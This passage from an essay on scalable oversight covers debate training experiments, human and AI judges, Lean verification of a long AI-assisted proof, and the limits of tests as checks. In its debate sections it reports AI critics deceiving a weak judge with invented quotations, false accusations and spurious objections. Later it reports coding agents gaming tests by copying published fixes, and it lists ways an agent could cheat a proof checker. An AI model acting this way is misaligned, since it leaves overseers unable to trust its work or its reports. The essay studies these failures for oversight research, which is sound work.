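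In that experiment, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. Its verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the solver could also answer the critique. With that reply, the solver became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found in experiments without training.

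### A critic with its own reasons to mislead

Debate adds a second agent that earns reward by influencing the judge. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players.

They therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. The cap kept the game balanced, but at 150 words the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Even then, the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

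The 150-word cap also prevents an honest critic from making some errors clear to a weaker reader, and the physics debates suggest that such errors will be common on harder problems. A length limit favours whichever side has the shorter argument, which may not be the honest side.

Even short critiques were sometimes dishonest. In some runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for turning the judge against the solver. It conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and others, the solver's accuracy also rose while the critic learned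 to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Accuracy under debate stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, below the level reached with verified answers. The researchers do not know why, but a further experiment offers a clue. They trained the critic on fixed solutions, with rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned to judge solutions accurately when it only had to say whether each was correct, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth.

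A network no larger than the agent could therefore predict some of the judge's remaining errors, and having the answer was not enough for the critic to correct them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

The judge was told to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, which made persuasion harder. A flawed solution can still end with the right number, so a critic who exposes a false step has not shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

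### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people gained more from debate than most AI judges did. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic airliners, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of them had started with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain their low initial accuracy. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

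Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain that drop. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These judges did not have the evidence, since they saw only the two statements and the debate, with no source text. The human judges mostly lacked facts, while the AI judges had probably been trained on many of those facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, the human judges' gain shows that debate can pass on facts, but it is weak evidence that debate helps someone complete a difficult calculation.

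In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a chatbot was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question the chatbot but not consult anything else, so they too lacked the evidence. With the chatbot's help they were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone.

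Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate with one turn per side. They did not do significantly better overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong and moved less towards its preferred answer. Reading both sides seems to have made people defer less to the chatbot, which helps only when it is wrong.

In a second experiment, participants could research the chatbot's answers online, so the evidence was now available to anyone with the time and skill to find and interpret it. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and others have since turned to free-form debate, the format the OpenAI team had started with, in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

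The way an assistant presents its findings can make people more or less careful. Jain and colleagues had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and let them search the web so that they had access to the evidence. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI checker 60.5%.

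Leaving those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Like the gpt-oss judge, they seem to have checked less when shown a conclusion. But the advantage of seeing only the evidence disappeared as people gained practice.

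### Whether these tasks could hide a false step

The code problems and puzzles are unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments, because one failing input is enough to refute a program and one wrong cell is enough to refute a solution to a grid puzzle. Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple, because its difficulty comes from specialised content rather than long chains of reasoning.

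Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their debates, which lack the structure that the theory assumes. In the mathematics debates, the judge had to weigh a whole solution against a whole critique, whereas the rules that Barnes and others tested on people narrow a dispute to one claim. None of these experiments therefore tests the newer rules that require stable arguments.

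The mathematics experiment comes closest, because a critic that can recognise a wrong answer but cannot persuade the judge is in a similar position to Barnes with the two pipes. But Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often the critic could name the false step. A judge that rarely changed its verdict, or a critique cut off by a length limit, would have produced the same result. Competition problems also have fairly short solutions, so a capable critic has a good chance of finding the mistake.

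A null result on tasks like these provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments. When debate failed to help the gpt-oss judge, the critic had no better idea of the right answer than the judge did, so debate would have failed even if every false step had been easy to find. The successes also provide limited evidence, because they show that debate can help when a short refutation exists but don't show what happens when the only refutation is long.

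Researchers could separate these explanations, which accuracy alone does not distinguish, by recording how the critic and judge respond to each wrong answer. If the critic does not detect that the answer is wrong, it needs to be more capable. If it detects this but cannot find the mistake, the argument is obfuscated. If it identifies the mistake and the judge still approves the answer, the judge is at fault.

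Finding suitable tasks is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that ordinary training on human feedback already works well on simple tasks, while current systems may be unable to learn from debates on very complex ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments with code and puzzles, reports a similar problem. The researchers found that their models already solved nearly everything in some collections of problems, and they abandoned several others because the labels were often wrong. When an argument is long enough for every participant to miss a mistake in it, the people who write the answer key can miss it too.

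## The Riemann hypothesis proof: approving an argument too long to read

A computer can rule out hidden mistakes in a mathematical argument far too long for anyone to read, if the argument is written in a language the computer can check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Reading it at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take 97 years.

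The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which would still take the same reader five months. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes running both versions through several checking programs, which found no errors. These overseers were right to approve the proof, even though none of them could follow the argument.

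### Checking a step without understanding it

The sum of two even numbers is always even, to take an example from The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. A fully written-out proof might go like this:

1. *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, by the definition of "even".
2. *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b*, by substitution.
3. 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), by the distributive law.
4. *m* + *n* is even, by the definition of "even".

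A program can check line 3 using only the distributive law. It compares the line with the rule and accepts it if the two match. The check doesn't require any information about why someone would factor out the 2 or what the rest of the proof does.

Suppose someone tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, and writes (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b*) + 1. No rule permits that line, because the two 1s add up to 2, so the program rejects the proof. It would reject the proof even if the other 17 million lines were correct. Valid rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so any attempted proof of a false statement must break a rule somewhere, and the program checks every step.

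Lean divides the work between two parts, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large part translates the author's shortcuts into elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks those steps against fixed rules. People need to trust only the kernel, because it checks whatever the translation produces. A fault in the translation may cause a good proof to fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid step.

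A human reader's small chance of error at each step adds up over a long argument, and this proof contains about 1.5 million separate definitions and results. A kernel's errors don't accumulate in the same way, because it applies the same few rules at every step. If its programmers have implemented those rules correctly, it is as reliable on the last step as on the first.

The checking is also quick. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker verified the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 7,500 definitions and results a second. A few steps required long calculations. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded another checker's default limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The time needed for checking therefore depends on the length of the proof, including any calculations it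 requires.

The difficulty of finding a proof doesn't affect how much work it takes to check. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and at each one there were ten plausible ways to continue. A blind search might have to try 10^1000 sequences, but checking the finished proof only requires checking 1,000 steps.

### Ways to cheat a checker

An agent rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to get bad proofs accepted. Pretending to be the judge in comments won votes in the experiment on competition mathematics, but it has no effect on a kernel, which never receives the comments. A dishonest author could still try to assume the conclusion, prove an easier statement or exploit a bug.

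Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? The verification notice answers all four.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, and here the list contained only the language's three standard axioms. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of missing steps in a proof, but any such gap would have appeared in the list. To check that the code proved the right statement, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

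Bugs in the kernel are the hardest possibility to rule out. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. Several of these checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The community ran these checks on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

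Two of the checkers also correctly returned no verdict when they could not check the proof. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that Sutherland tried first did not support one kind of definition that the proof used. In earlier experiments, by contrast, many of the human graders and AI judges approved work they had not managed to check.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug that let the same false step through. An agent trained for long enough against a single checker might find a bug in it. Running the final proof through checkers not used in training is an easy way to guard against this.

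### What the Kepler referees were 99% sure of

Mathematicians already knew how hard it is to approve a very long proof by reading it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for four years. They could not certify all of it, but according to Xataka they said they were 99% certain it was correct.

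The proof's validity was a matter of logic, and the referees had all the evidence needed to settle it. The 99% therefore measured how far they trusted their own unfinished checking. On one reading, if they checked a hundred proofs this thoroughly and found no serious fault in any, they would still expect about one to be wrong. Nobody could test whether they were calibrated in this sense, because nobody had a hundred such proofs whose validity was already known.

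The 99% was also only the probability that the proof was correct. If the proof had failed, the conjecture could still have been true, and most mathematicians would have gone on believing it.

Being 99% sure is enough for most decisions, but mathematicians build on one another's results, so 1% doubts would add up across a theory as they do across the steps of a long argument.

Hales decided that only a computer could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a version of the proof that a computer could check, and it finished in August 2014. Flyspeck removed the remaining doubt about the conjecture without any new observation, by completing the computation the referees had been unable to finish. It did not show that every page of the 1998 manuscript was right, since the team had to rewrite the argument in formal language.

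People spent more than eleven years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The AI system that helped find the argument for the Riemann hypothesis also helped write it in Lean, so the overseers only had to run the checkers. This arrangement is much better for an overseer with little time, because the AI system does the laborious part and gains nothing by doing it dishonestly.

### The line that people still have to read

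A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that they need to read only two files to do this. Those files contain everything the proof is meant to establish, and the other 175,185 only support it.

The main statement takes up one line of Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*,

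if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, it is the sum of 1/n^s over the positive whole numbers *n*, and it extends to other values of *s* in a standard way. Its zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Mathematicians already knew that the function is zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement excludes them. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the function has no value but Mathlib assigns one by convention because Lean requires a value everywhere.

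A small mistake in such a line could make the proof worthless. Suppose the line restricted *s* to numbers with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function is never zero there, so the statement would be true whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is. The checker would accept a short proof of it, and every step would be valid.

Two things make such a slip very unlikely here. First, Alpöge and Claude did not write the statement, which David Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, when they had no stake in this proof. Second, Loeffler and Stoll's project had also used the surrounding definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed a serious mistake in those definitions. Such testing matters because the line is less self-contained than it looks. A file with only the five theorems Alpöge proved,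 and the material needed to state them, contains 51,692 definitions and results.

Disputes arise more easily when the statement being proved is new. In October 2026 OpenAI announced results on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and the physicists assessing the work later released a Lean proof. OpenAI said in its press release that the work included a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and proving this is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, calls this extremely misleading. The official description of the problem excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing that the limit has the required properties. Woit argues that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense.

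Woit is a harsh critic, and the physicists who assessed the work were much more positive. Both sides can accept the Lean proof, because they disagree about whether its theorem is the one the press release led people to expect, which a proof checker cannot settle.

### Correct but not yet understood

A checker can accept a proof that nobody understands. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026). Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he warned his account of those parts "might make zero sense" and referred doubters to the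 code.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses that it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean code has no such gaps, so the guide shows how far human understanding lags behind the verification.

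Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he still had small doubts about. According to slides published by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze described the software as an assistant for navigating a jungle.

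But a reward for accepted proofs gives an agent no reason to write clearly. Rewarding short proofs does not solve this, because a shorter proof can be harder to read. When Sernau and colleagues shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they produced a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, and a reward for brevity would have favored the compact one.

Some mathematicians see understanding as much of the point of mathematics. In an October 2026 lecture, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it alone now harms the field. The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are requiring authors to explain their work on video. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without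 understanding them.

A video of the author explaining the argument provides evidence about the author that a finished paper no longer does. But it is far weaker evidence than a formal proof, because people have to judge the explanation, and someone can learn to explain an argument fluently without being able to defend it.

### Tests, specifications and goals that nobody has written down

The success with the Riemann hypothesis might suggest that training can now produce many other kinds of reliable work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The range of work this covers depends on what counts as a definite test.

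Most software comes with tests, which compare a program's output with the right answer on particular inputs and are much weaker than a proof. The graders who ran a few tests of their own still approved many wrong programs, and running more tests helps less than one might hope. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tried only about one in a trillion of them.

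A proof can cover all inputs at once. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input.

Someone still has to define "correct". A natural requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that returns every file unchanged meets this requirement without compressing anything. The specification could also require that the output follow a published format and that ordinary text shrink by some amount. Each added requirement excludes another useless program, but only after somebody has thought of that requirement.

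The specification must also describe the program that people run. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. They do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Even if all three match, the cryptographic proof shows only which model wrote the reply, not whether the reply is good advice.

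Training makes such gaps more harmful. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) studied coding agents rewarded when their changes to a program pass its tests. The team built its tasks from programmers' real corrections on the code-sharing site GitHub, and required each set of tests to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code. Even so, some tests had nothing to do with the written instructions, and some passed only if the code repeated a spelling mistake from the original programmer's version.

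The agents also found ways to pass the tests without doing the work, such as looking up the published correction. As with the plagiarised essay, the code may be correct, and the fault lies in where it came from. No test or proof about the finished code could reveal this. The Qwen Team therefore filtered out badly matched tasks and monitored what the agents did while they worked. On three collections of programming problems, the share that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These large gains depend on another fallible judge, which the team expects to have to keep improving as the agents improve.

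Formal checking could also help with arguments outside mathematics and software. A formal version of the false argument about the two pipes would have to state the assumptions of Bernoulli's principle and apply the principle consistently, so a checker would reject the step that Barnes could not find. But somebody would first have to describe the pipes in equations, and the checker would not catch a mistake in that translation. The debater who switched between two meanings of "iceberg" would have to choose one, and people would have to check that it was the one used in the puzzle.

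For many goals, no such translation exists. A checker could confirm that red wheat has the higher expected harvest according to a table of soils and seasons, but not that the table describes the farm accurately. A formal statement of good medical advice would have to specify how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, for a patient who may not have decided. Anyone able to write that statement would already have made most of the judgements the developers wanted an overseer to make.
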